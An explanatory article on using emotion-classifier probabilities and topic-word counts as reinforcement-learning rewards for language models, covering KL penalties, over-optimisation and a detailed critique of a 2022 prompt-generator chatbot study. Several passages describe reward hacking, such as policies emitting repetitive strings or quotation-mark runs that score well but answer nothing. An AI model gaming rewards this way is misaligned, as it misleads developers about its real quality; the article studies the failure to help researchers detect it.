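# Emotion Classifiers and Topic-Word Counts as Rewards for Language Models, and How They Fail

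## Language models, rewards and proxies

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Developers can steer such a model by having a second program score each text the model produces, then adjusting the model so that the scores rise. Two of the simplest scores are the probability that an emotion classifier gives to a label such as joy, and the number of words from a topic list that appear in the text. Both take very little computation, but a text can score higher without being more joyful or conveying anything about the topic.

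### Probabilities over texts

The units are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening "My weekend was", a model might assign "great" a probability of 0.2, and after "great" it might assign a full stop a probability of 0.5. The continuation "great." then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a text of any length, so a language model is also a probability distribution over whole texts. Steering means changing that distribution so that some replies become more probable and others less.

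A language model writes by sampling: it draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, and a T below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used a T of 0.7 when its model continued excerpts from books.

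Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability it assigns to output y given prompt x. They also keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, as a standard for ordinary text.

### The reward loop

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in rounds:

1. The policy generates replies to a batch of prompts.
2. A reward function gives each reply a number.
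3. The optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies that scored above average become more probable, and replies that scored below average less so.
4. The changed policy generates the next batch.

A run can go through thousands or even millions of batches, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods. The third step is the work of a policy gradient method. The names that recur in this literature are REINFORCE, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and they share one core:

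change in parameters ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(y|x)

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make reply y more probable. The advantage is the reply's reward minus a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get. The update moves the parameters along the gradient if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Suppose, as a toy example of one update, that the wanted emotion is joy and the prompt asks about a weekend. The policy can give only two replies, "It was fine" and "It was wonderful", each with probability 0.5. Sampling yields one of each, and the classifier gives them joy probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.3 and +0.3. The policy has one adjustable number per reply, both initially zero, and each reply's probability is proportional to e raised to its number. For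 "wonderful", the gradient is +0.5 on its own number and −0.5 on the other; for "fine", the signs are reversed. Multiplying by the advantages and averaging over the two samples gives a step of +0.15 for "wonderful" and −0.15 for "fine", at a learning rate of 1. The probability of "wonderful" rises from 0.50 to 0.574.

The three methods differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline and how they limit the update. REINFORCE can use a plain average of recent rewards. PPO trains another network to predict the reward, and it clips the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the toy case the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO's advantages are −1 and +1, and the same step would raise the probability of "wonderful"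 to 0.73. Classifier scores of 0.01 and 0.03 would produce the same change, because the advantages depend only on how the rewards compare within the group. Small differences in score can therefore have large effects on the policy.

This arithmetic does not depend on why a reply scored well. The update would be the same if the second reply had scored 0.8 because of an exclamation mark. A real language model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so an update that makes one reply more probable tends to make similar replies more probable too, including others with exclamation marks.

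### KL divergence

Some brake on the loop is usually necessary, because the highest-scoring text may be nothing like normal language. The common brake is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, gives it as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

where P is here the policy and Q the reference model. In words: for every possible text, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each text by how often the policy produces it.

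In the toy case the reference model gives each reply a probability of 0.5. If training takes the policy to 0.9 for "wonderful" and 0.1 for "fine", the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. After the single update above it was 0.01, and a policy that always answered "wonderful" would reach 0.69. Swapping the two distributions changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51. Lambert points out that the colloquial name "KL distance" is therefore inexact, because a true distance is the same in both directions.

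Ziegler and colleagues built the penalty into the reward. The optimiser no longer maximises the raw score r but

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where ρ is the reference model and β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of departing from it. (For any given reward and β, an exact formula describes the best possible policy.) In their main sentiment experiment they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats, over continuations of some 24 tokens. That is a long way from the toy case. An average log-ratio of 10 means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

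Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular control in training from human feedback as of 2026, but notes that many developers switch it off when the reward comes from a program that checks answers.

### The wanted quality and its proxy

Proxy rewards are measurable stand-ins for qualities that are harder to measure. A developer who wants cheerful replies can use a classifier's probability in place of a reader's judgement, and one who wants replies about a topic can count words related to it. *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses a list of words such as "athlete", "baseball" and "coach" to steer chatbots towards sports. A sentence gains reward for each listed word, however the word is used.

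People could rate the replies instead, but not fast enough to keep up with training. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' main training runs used 2 million sampled continuations, whereas 5,000 human comparisons were enough for their work on style. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its automatic scores to rate the continuations during training. Human judgment is also noisy, whereas a program gives the same text the same score every time. When the researchers picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and on sentiment they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time (chance would give 25%).

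Zhou and Wang (2017) also wanted to save money, so in *MojiTalk* they used the emojis in about 600,000 Twitter conversations as emotion labels instead of paying annotators. The case for word and format checks is similar. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that these checks are reproducible, they scale, and they need neither a human rater nor a second language model as judge.

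A proxy that is reliable on ordinary text can become unreliable when a model is trained to maximise it. Ordinary sentences with many sports words are usually about sport, but rewarding a model for using sports words can weaken that link. Lambert cites the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Typically, the true quality first improves along with the proxy, then declines while the proxy keeps rising. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too narrowly. Because the fault lies in the score, an over-optimised policy may score just as well on new prompts, so testing on them does not expose the problem.

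Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy without improving the quality it stands for. The term does not imply that the model intends this, since the four steps of the loop are enough to produce it.

### Misjudging and being gamed

A score can fail in two ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

An emotion classifier can misjudge ordinary text. *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (Su, Jhan and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of up to 82% for the emotion detector behind its reward. At best, the detector mislabels about 18 of every 100 sentences from human conversation. These errors make the reward noisy, occasionally scoring a gloomy reply too high or a cheerful one too low. If the errors follow no pattern, they should largely cancel out over many batches.

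Or the policy can game it, by producing text that ordinary writing hardly contains and that happens to score well. Imagine a classifier that gives 0.99 to the string "yay yay yay", and a policy that produces this string once in 1,000 replies while its other replies average 0.10. A test on ordinary text would barely register the fault, which affects a tenth of one per cent of cases. In the loop, however, the string earns an advantage of nearly 0.9 every time it comes up. It becomes more common, the next batch contains more of it, and the process feeds itself. An accuracy figure measures the first kind of error and says very little about the second. (The loop can only reinforce what the policy samples, so a flaw that no reply ever touches does no harm. With millions of samples that is limited comfort.)

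A model can game a score even when the score is correct by its own rule. *LIFT* (2026) describes training with a verifier, a short program that checks stated requirements, such as the presence of a keyword. The verifier gave full reward whenever a reply met every such requirement in the prompt, and did not check whether the reply answered the question. Over 390 training steps, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. When asked to include quotations nested three deep, the model produced a string of quotation marks and numerals and received full reward.

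Ziegler and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is valid. This guards against gaming the reward, but it doesn't help if the classifier already misjudges ordinary text.

Results from finished systems often mix the two errors. In the same study, labellers preferred a policy trained on human judgments to one trained on a sentiment classifier in 77% of contexts. The classifier had been trained on Amazon product reviews, while the policy was continuing passages from books, so misjudgment of unfamiliar prose could account for much of the gap. The comparison cannot separate this misjudgment from gaming.

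### Perplexity, Self-BLEU and coherence

Researchers who suspect that a reward has come apart from quality usually look at further automatic measures.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, often GPT-2. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a reply whose tokens each had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Text with low perplexity is predictable, but it isn't necessarily good. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the policy began repeating phrases.

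Self-BLEU measures how similar a system's outputs are to one another. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) defined it as the average BLEU score (a measure of word overlap from machine translation) of each output against all the others. Higher values mean less diversity. However, the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites reports that Self-BLEU can fail to detect mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing a handful of near-identical texts.

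The coherence score is a separate model's estimate of how well a reply fits what came before it. Su, Chi and colleagues used DialogRPT, a ranking model tuned on 133 million items of human feedback.

All three are also proxies. They are informative mainly because the reward does not include them, and a policy trained on them could game them too.

### From emojis to word checks

In 2017 Zhou and Wang trained a classifier on 64 emojis and used the probability of the target emoji as a REINFORCE reward, with the classifier's probability for the human's actual reply as the baseline. Accuracy on the target emoji rose only from 41.4% to 42.1%, as measured by the same classifier that supplied the reward. They warned that the reward alone could quickly drive the model towards generic replies, and kept the ordinary training objective alongside it. *Scalable Sentiment for Sequence-to-sequence Chatbot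 Response with Performance Analysis* (2018) combined a sentiment classifier's score with two coherence scores in a weighted sum. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues added a KL penalty to a sentiment reward for GPT-2. In 2021 Su, Jhan and colleagues rewarded a chatbot when its partner replied at length, with a given emotion or with words from a list. Because that reward on its own led the chatbot to ignore what it was replying to, they added a second term, the likelihood of its reply under another language model. In 2022 Su, Chi and colleagues applied emotion and word-count rewards to the chatbot's own replies. Emotion rewards have remained in use, and *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a dialogue model with PPO on the emotion that a simulated user shows next, scored as +1, 0 or −1. By 2026 word checks were also in use again, as verifiers in the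 instruction training of general-purpose models. Yoon and colleagues used training data containing 95,373 prompts, each with one to five requirements that a program can check.

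## A chatbot steered by an emotion score and a topic-word count

Two chatbot studies, from 2021 and 2022, used an emotion score and a topic-word count together as rewards. The second also reported measures that its rewards left out, which show how the replies changed as the scores rose. The chatbots were small and are long obsolete.

In 2021 Su, Jhan and colleagues trained a chatbot to influence its conversation partner, rewarding it based on the partner's next reply. They scored emotion by how far the reply was from a target on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), and scored word use by how often listed words appeared. With a list of food words, the reward rose but the chatbot's messages became less relevant. It asked questions such as "What is your favorite food?", and a partner who answers that will mention food whatever the conversation was about.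 The researchers also ran a trial with 19 people. In the published abstract, they claimed only that the chatbot influenced human replies "to a certain extent".

In *Few-shot Prompting Toward Controllable Response Generation*, Su, Chi and colleagues (2022) instead scored the steered chatbot's own reply. (The paper also circulated as *Learning to Generate Prompts for Dialogue Generation through Reinforcement Learning*, the title used above when discussing its list of sports words.) They wanted a method that would work on models such as GPT-3, whose parameters OpenAI had not released, so they left the chatbot unchanged and trained a second model to write text placed before the user's message.

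### A trained prompt in front of a frozen chatbot

The system handles each message in five steps:

1. It puts the target c, such as joy or sports, in front of the user's message x.
2. A prompt generator G reads both and writes a prompt, p = G([c; x]).
3. The system puts p in front of x and passes the result to the frozen chatbot C, which writes a reply, C([p; x]).
4. A reward function scores the reply.
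5. PPO adjusts the generator's parameters and leaves the chatbot's alone.

The policy here is the generator, which writes the prompts, while the reward is computed from the chatbot's replies. PPO can still work because it makes a prompt more probable whenever the reply to it scores well. Training doesn't require knowing how the chatbot turns a prompt into a gloomy or cheerful reply, so an API that returns text is enough.

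Freezing the chatbot's parameters does not protect its replies, which also depend on the input. The generator may put any string there, including one that no user would type. The paper's reward formulas contain no KL penalty to discourage this, and they drop the likelihood term that the 2021 study had added to its reward. The reward depends only on the reply, so a cheerful reply gets the same reward whether the message is about a funeral or a wedding.

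### The two rewards

For emotion, the reward is

R = B(y | C([p; x]))

where y is the target emotion and B is a classifier that the researchers built on BERT, an earlier Google language model, to recognise 27 emotions. The reward is therefore the classifier probability itself.

The researchers took a word list for each topic from Enchanted Learning, an educational website, and rewarded replies for how often they used the listed words. They dropped some lists whose words were too unrelated in meaning, but lists named "irregularverbs" and "nounandverb" remained among the training topics.

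The paper does not make clear whether "frequency" is a plain count or a count divided by the length of the reply. The system reached a topic reward of 0.263 with one of the chatbots, which would mean about one listed word in every four replies if frequency is a plain count, but more than a quarter of all words if it is divided by length. The second would hardly be normal conversation. The plain count also looks more likely because GPT-3 scored 0.1 on the office list with no prompt, and it is hard to believe that a tenth of its ordinary words were office words.

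### Training and test targets

Each emotion and each topic was a separate task. The researchers trained on 21 emotions and 95 topics. For testing, they held out six emotions (annoyance, pride, joy, sadness, approval and confusion) and 21 or 22 topics, including office, dance, vegetables and mythical beasts. The paper's main text gives 21 test topics, but the appendix lists 22. The user messages came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations, each based on a situation in which the speaker felt a given emotion.

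Training on one target at a time was slow, so the researchers also tried multi-task training, with eight randomly chosen targets in each epoch. They then gave the generator 0, 10 or 500 examples of a target it had not been trained on. For comparison, they trained a plain generator directly from DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 tuned on 147 million Reddit dialogues, using only the examples for the new target. DialoGPT was also the starting point for the other generators, and a frozen copy of it served as one of the chatbots. The other chatbots were Facebook's Blenderbot and Ada, the fastest model in the GPT-3 family. Because of cost, the researchers tested Ada on only two targets, pride and office.

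### Results on DialoGPT and Blenderbot

The table gives the results on the held-out targets. The hand-written prompt is "Making the following response full of" followed by the target's name.

| Frozen chatbot | Prompt from | Emotion reward | Coherence | Topic reward | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | no prompt | 0.089 | 0.749 | 0.004 | 0.749 |
| DialoGPT | hand-written | 0.201 | 0.646 | 0.009 | 0.604 |
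| DialoGPT | plain generator, 0 examples | 0.092 | 0.665 | 0.005 | 0.655 |
| DialoGPT | multi-task generator, 0 examples | 0.133 | 0.657 | 0.092 | 0.412 |
| DialoGPT | multi-task generator, 10 examples | 0.183 | 0.654 | 0.156 | 0.393 |
| DialoGPT | plain generator, 500 examples | 0.747 | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.448 |
| DialoGPT | multi-task generator, 500 examples | 0.653 | 0.441 | 0.249 | 0.370 |
| Blenderbot | no prompt | 0.069 | 0.877 | 0.007 | 0.877 |
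| Blenderbot | hand-written | 0.149 | 0.864 | 0.017 | 0.866 |
| Blenderbot | plain generator, 0 examples | 0.078 | 0.823 | 0.008 | 0.823 |
| Blenderbot | multi-task generator, 0 examples | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.061 | 0.647 |
| Blenderbot | multi-task generator, 10 examples | 0.147 | 0.823 | 0.112 | 0.570 |
| Blenderbot | plain generator, 500 examples | 0.312 | 0.752 | 0.100 | 0.671 |
| Blenderbot | multi-task generator, 500 examples | 0.288 | 0.809 | 0.227 | 0.482 |

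The largest gain came from the plain generator on DialoGPT. After 500 examples, the emotion reward rose from 0.089 to 0.747, while coherence fell from 0.749 to 0.39. The same generator raised the topic reward from 0.004 to 0.263, while coherence fell to 0.448. In both cases, the ranking model behind the coherence score estimated, on average, a less than 50% chance that a reply was a response to what the user had said.

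In the emotion runs, the plain generator also lowered perplexity from 20.4 to 8.7 and raised Self-BLEU from 0.887 to 0.942, so the replies became more predictable and more alike. The multi-task generator raised Self-BLEU by as much, but it raised perplexity too, to 25.2. The two generators had similar rewards but evidently pushed the chatbot towards different kinds of text.

Some of the coherence loss comes from putting extra text in front of the message, not from optimizing the reward. On DialoGPT, the plain generator barely changed the emotion reward before it had seen any examples, but coherence had already dropped to 0.665. That drop is nearly a quarter of the eventual loss. On Blenderbot, the extra text accounts for over 40% of the loss in the emotion runs.

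Blenderbot lost less coherence than the other chatbot, but its emotion reward also rose less. With the plain generator, its emotion reward reached only 0.312, and its coherence was still 0.752. Both chatbots lost a little over 0.5 points of coherence for each point of emotion reward gained, so these figures do not show that Blenderbot would have stayed more coherent if its emotion reward had risen as much. With the multi-task generator, Blenderbot lost only about 0.3 points of coherence per point of emotion reward.

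For emotion, the hand-written prompts did well without any training. On Blenderbot, the prompt in the table got a slightly higher reward than the multi-task generator did after ten examples, with higher coherence. On DialoGPT, it also got a slightly higher reward, with about the same coherence. For topics, both hand-written prompts were nearly useless, and training made a large difference.

The researchers also tried a generator that read only the target, not the user's message. It did worse than the multi-task generator on topics but beat every other method on emotion with Blenderbot. A prompt chosen without regard to the message can score well because the reward doesn't depend on the message.

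### Pride and office words on GPT-3

Su, Chi and colleagues call the GPT-3 results promising and say that coherence, perplexity and diversity stayed comparable, but the rows for 500 examples are less reassuring.

| Target | Prompt from | Reward | Perplexity | Coherence | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | no prompt | 0.037 | 9.8 | 0.755 | 0.888 |
| Pride | plain generator | 0.714 | 17.2 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
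| Pride | multi-task generator | 0.789 | 3.7 | 0.416 | 0.947 |
| Office | no prompt | 0.100 | 9.8 | 0.755 | 0.888 |
| Office | plain generator | 0.471 | 14.0 | 0.465 | 0.933 |
| Office | multi-task generator | 0.544 | 19.5 | 0.840 | 0.858 |

By reward alone, the multi-task generator's 0.789 is the best result for pride. But its replies had a perplexity of 3.7, which means that GPT-2 gave the typical token a probability of about 0.27, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3's unprompted replies. Coherence almost halved, and Self-BLEU rose to 0.947. Together, the four figures suggest that the generator repeated a few stock phrases that the classifier labels as proud, whatever the user said.

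The plain generator earned nearly as high a reward for pride, 0.714, but its coherence rose above the unprompted level and its replies became more varied. For office words the results were reversed, and the plain generator produced the poorer text. Each method therefore did well once and badly once, at rewards that differ by less than 0.08, so a reader could not have told the good outcome from the bad one by the reward alone. The tables do not report the spread over repeated runs, so chance may have decided which generator produced the poor text.

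With fewer examples, steering towards pride failed outright. After ten examples both generators scored 0.008, below GPT-3 with no prompt.

### Why topics cost more coherence than emotions

The researchers found that topic rewards damaged coherence more than emotion rewards did. They suggested that this is because a reply's topic depends more on the message it answers than its emotion does. A chatbot steered towards musical instruments has to bring them up even in a conversation about a lost dog, but it can express joy or annoyance about nearly anything and still reply to the point.

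The multi-task results with few examples fit this account well. After ten examples, coherence on DialoGPT was 0.654 for emotions and 0.393 for topics, and on Blenderbot it was 0.823 and 0.57. After 500 examples, coherence was higher for emotions in only four of the six comparisons across the three chatbots. It was higher for topics with the plain generator on DialoGPT (0.448, against 0.39 for emotions) and with the multi-task generator on GPT-3 (0.84 for office words, against 0.416 for pride).

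A likely explanation is that emotion can fit the context, but the reward does not require it to. Under light pressure, the model may raise its score most easily by writing ordinary replies in a warmer or sadder tone, but under heavy pressure, a stock exclamation that suits no particular message can score higher. The emotion reward was very high in both exceptions (0.747 and 0.789), which is consistent with this explanation, but two cases are limited evidence. The emotion and topic rewards also can't be compared at equal pressure, because a probability and a word frequency are on different scales.

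Before seeing any examples of a new topic, the multi-task generator earned an average reward of 0.092 on DialoGPT. If the reward is a plain count, at most about nine replies in 100 contained a listed word. Even if those nine had no coherence at all and the rest were unharmed, average coherence would have fallen only from 0.749 to 0.68. It fell to 0.412, so the prompts must also have made many replies without a listed word less coherent. Those replies may have been about the topic in words that were not on the list, which would support the researchers' account, or the prompts may simply have been poor input.

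### The human ratings

The researchers hired US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of replies to the same message. One reply came from the multi-task system and the other from a baseline, either the chatbot without a prompt or the plain generator. The workers judged which reply was more fluent, which fitted the message better, and which was closer to the target emotion or topic. Three workers judged each of the five results per target, giving 330 judgments on topics and 90 on emotions.

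Su, Chi and colleagues conclude that their method beat both baselines on the target quality and maintained fluency and coherence. The workers' judgments are the study's best evidence that the steering was real, because the workers read the replies without consulting the classifier or the word list. But the 90 emotion judgments cover only 30 pairs of replies, each judged by three workers. A split near 50–50 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if all 90 judgments were independent, and about 18 if the three workers always agreed.

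It is also unclear which replies the workers saw. The paper does not report how many examples the generator had been trained on when it produced them. If it was ten or fewer, the coherence finding is compatible with the automatic emotion scores and provides little evidence about the high-reward systems. The text names DialoGPT as the generator for this test, but half the chart captions name Blenderbot.

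The study uses the reward as its main measure of success. The rise from 0.089 to 0.747 shows that PPO found prompts whose replies the classifier scores highly, but not how much of the rise a human reader would recognise as emotion, because the same classifier trained the system and graded it. A second classifier, trained on different data, would have been a stronger test. The topic reward has the same weakness, because the study had no automatic check of whether a reply with more office words was about an office.

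The paper's ethics section discusses the risk of deliberate misuse instead, such as training prompts to make a chatbot arouse anxiety or use racist terms. The proposed defences include a classifier to detect steered chatbots and a label on their replies.

### Later prompt writers for frozen models

Researchers had already used rewards to train prompts. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that controlled a language model's topic, and longer prompts gave higher topic accuracy. *RLPrompt* (Deng, 2023) kept every language model frozen, including the one that wrote the prompts, and trained only a small network inserted into it. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to write hints for a larger one, such as keywords to include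 in a summary. It reports a 41.4% improvement in ChatGPT's performance using 80 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a standard dialogue dataset.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to recent commercial models. A small open model writes advice for each input, a frozen model follows it, and GRPO updates the small model based on the result. One of the rewards is again a word count. Each simulated user prefers reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. The reward is 1 for an exact match and falls as the review's length moves further from the preferred one. The trained advisor averaged a reward of 0.94 with GPT-4o mini. Unlike a reward for topic words, this one has a target value, and exceeding it lowers the reward.

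Asawa and colleagues also measured abilities that the reward left out. GPT-4o mini solved mathematics problems about as well with the length-trained advisor as without it. On tax calculations, though, an untrained advisor cut GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, which shows that extra text can do harm even without training on a reward. They also estimated how much freezing the main model reduces performance. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, training an open model directly raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4, while training an advisor for it raised the score to 39.0.

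Two papers from autumn 2026 train with richer signals than a single score. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) begins with supervised training on advice that, in hindsight, would have made the frozen model succeed. *AdviSD* (2026) trains with written feedback on completed interactions. Its advisor can also abstain, unlike the 2022 generator, which put a prompt in front of every message. In one recorded booking task, the advisor gave advice after six of the main model's 13 responses.

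## The emotion classifier as a reward, and where it misjudges text

Su, Chi and colleagues used a classifier for 27 emotions both to train and to grade their 2022 chatbot. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments published by Google researchers, has the same number of emotions and comes with a detailed account of how people labelled the comments and how well a classifier learned the labels. It is therefore a good example for showing what the probability in such a reward measures and which text gets a higher probability than it should.

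### The comments and their labels

For *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), 82 raters labelled 58,009 English comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. The comments are 3 to 30 tokens long. The researchers removed comments with offensive or adult terms but kept milder swearing, which they considered central to negative emotions. They used a pilot model's predictions to remove some comments expressing the more common emotions, but admiration is still 30 times as frequent as grief in the final dataset.

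Three raters labeled each comment, and two more joined if no two of them chose the same label. They saw only the comment, not the post it answered or the name of the forum. They were told to mark only the emotions they were reasonably confident the writer had expressed, and to choose neutral if they were sure of none. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, and three or more agreed for 31%.

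Before training a classifier, the researchers removed every label that only one rater had chosen. Each comment then has a yes or no for each emotion, so a comment that two raters found joyful counts the same as one that all three did.

### From a comment to a probability

BERT turns a comment into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers added a final layer that computes a raw score s for each of the 28 labels from this list, and a sigmoid function that converts the score into a probability:

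p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each label has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. One comment can score highly for both gratitude and approval.

The training loss for a label is

−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

where t is 1 if the comment has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model cannot tell 100 comments apart, and 70 of them have the joy label. The total loss is then lowest at p = 0.7. The classifier probability is therefore an estimate of how often raters would give the label to comments of that kind.

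### Accuracy by emotion

Demszky and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for each label. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really have the label, and recall is the share of comments with the label that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The average F1 is 0.46, and scores vary widely across labels.

| F1 | Labels |
|---|---|
| 0.70 and above | gratitude 0.86, amusement 0.80, love 0.78 |
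| 0.60 to 0.69 | neutral 0.68, remorse 0.66, admiration 0.65, fear 0.60 |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | curiosity 0.54, joy 0.51, optimism 0.51, surprise 0.50 |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | desire 0.49, sadness 0.49, anger 0.47, disgust 0.45, embarrassment 0.43 |
| 0.30 to 0.39 | caring 0.39, disapproval 0.39, confusion 0.37, approval 0.36, pride 0.36, nervousness 0.35, annoyance 0.34, excitement 0.34 |
| Below 0.30 | disappointment 0.28, realization 0.21, relief 0.15, grief 0.00 |

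For joy, precision is 0.39 and recall is 0.73, so about six in ten comments that the classifier flags as joyful do not have that label. In many of its errors, the classifier confuses a rare emotion with a common one of similar sentiment, such as pride with admiration. Merging the labels into six broad emotions plus neutral raises F1 to 0.64. Later models do somewhat better on the full set of labels, and the best in *Emo Pillars* (2025) has an F1 of about 0.55.

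F1 scores yes-or-no decisions, but a reward mostly has to rank better replies above worse ones. A classifier that flags too many comments as joyful can still rank them sensibly. The F1 of zero for grief is more worrying, because a classifier that has hardly learned to detect an emotion will give nearly every reply the same low probability. GRPO would then magnify the tiny differences that remain.

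### Confidence and intensity

The training data doesn't record how strong an emotion is. Suppose raters give the joy label to 95 of 100 comments like "That was nice, made me smile", but to only 40 of 100 like "I am literally screaming", because the rest express horror or outrage. A well-trained classifier would give the first kind a joy score of 0.95 and the second 0.40, even though the joyful comments of the second kind may express far more joy.

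With some GoEmotions labels, more intense text could score lower. The raters' guidelines define annoyance as mild anger and anger as a strong feeling of displeasure. If a policy is trained to sound annoyed and its replies become furious, the classifier may shift probability from annoyance to anger.

The probability also depends on how common the label was in the training data. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model with a separate output layer for each of three emotion datasets, then ran all three layers on the same texts. On 2,765 social media texts from the BRIGHTER dataset, the layer trained on BRIGHTER flagged 70.8% as fearful, while the layer trained on GoEmotions flagged 7.6%. Yet the two layers ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.897. Across 30 comparisons, correcting for how often each label occurred in training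 cut the average gap between probabilities from 0.193 to 0.096. A fear reward of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which data the classifier was trained on.

At the top of the scale, the sigmoid flattens the differences.

| Raw score s | Probability p | log p | Change in p per unit of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
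| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Raising the raw score from 2 to 4 adds 0.10 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Because of this saturation, the policy gains little from pushing the score higher. It also means that a natural, cheerful sentence and a string of exclamations can get almost the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the sentence.

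### Ways to turn the output into a reward

Developers can use the probability directly as the reward or convert it first. In the formulas below, p(y) is the probability of the wanted emotion in reply y.

| Reward | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | p(y) | Simple, and always between 0 and 1 |
| Log-probability | log p(y) | Strong pressure on replies that score very low |
| Threshold | 1 if p(y) ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | No extra reward once a reply is good enough |
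| Gain over a baseline | p(y) − p(h), where h is a human's reply | Credit only for beating the human's reply |
| Rank adjustment | α × [p(y) − p(h)] | Smaller updates when the wanted label already ranks high |
| Distance to a target valence | −\|v(y) − v*\| | A set degree of pleasantness, with a cost for overshooting |
| Probability per segment | average of p(eⱼ \| xⱼ) over segments j | A sequence of emotions in a longer text |

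Using log-probability instead of probability as the reward makes the most difference when the raw score is low. When the raw score rises from −4 to −2, the probability rises by only 0.10, from 0.02 to 0.12, but its logarithm rises by 1.9. The policy therefore gets a clear signal even if all its replies are far from the wanted emotion. Near the top of the scale, the logarithm flattens just as the probability does. A developer could avoid the flattening by using the raw score, but then the reward has no upper limit and a policy can keep increasing it by writing more extreme text.

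A threshold works only if it suits the text being scored. When Öhman and Koufakou applied a classifier trained on film subtitles to the social media texts, its F1 with the original threshold was 0.023. Choosing a new threshold on the social media data raised the F1 to 0.562 without changing the classifier. Used as a reward with the original threshold, the classifier would have given almost every reply 0, so there would have been almost no differences in reward for the optimiser to use.

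Valence rewards, like the one in the 2021 chatbot study, are highest at a target valence, so text that is too cheerful loses reward. They need a model that estimates how positive or negative a text is. *AI with Emotions* (2025) gave each GoEmotions label a position on scales of valence and arousal to evaluate text written by GPT models. However, if a developer averages such positions according to the classifier's probabilities, the score mixes up how likely an emotion is with how strong it is. If joy is at 0.8 and neutral at 0, a reply judged 50% likely to be joyful and 50% likely to be neutral gets 0.4, the same as one that is clearly but mildly pleasant. Ratings of degree would be a better basis. EmoBank, which *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes, has 10,062 sentences, each rated for valence by five to seven people on a scale from 1 to 5.

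### Baseline and rank in *MojiTalk*

Zhou and Wang scaled each update by the gain over the human's reply and by a factor α. If the target emoji had the highest probability, α was 0 and the reply caused no update. It was 0.5 if the emoji ranked second to fifth, and 1 if it ranked lower. With 64 emojis, a reply can express an emotion well and still get a probability of only 0.3, because similar emojis share the rest. Using rank instead of a fixed probability threshold allows for this.

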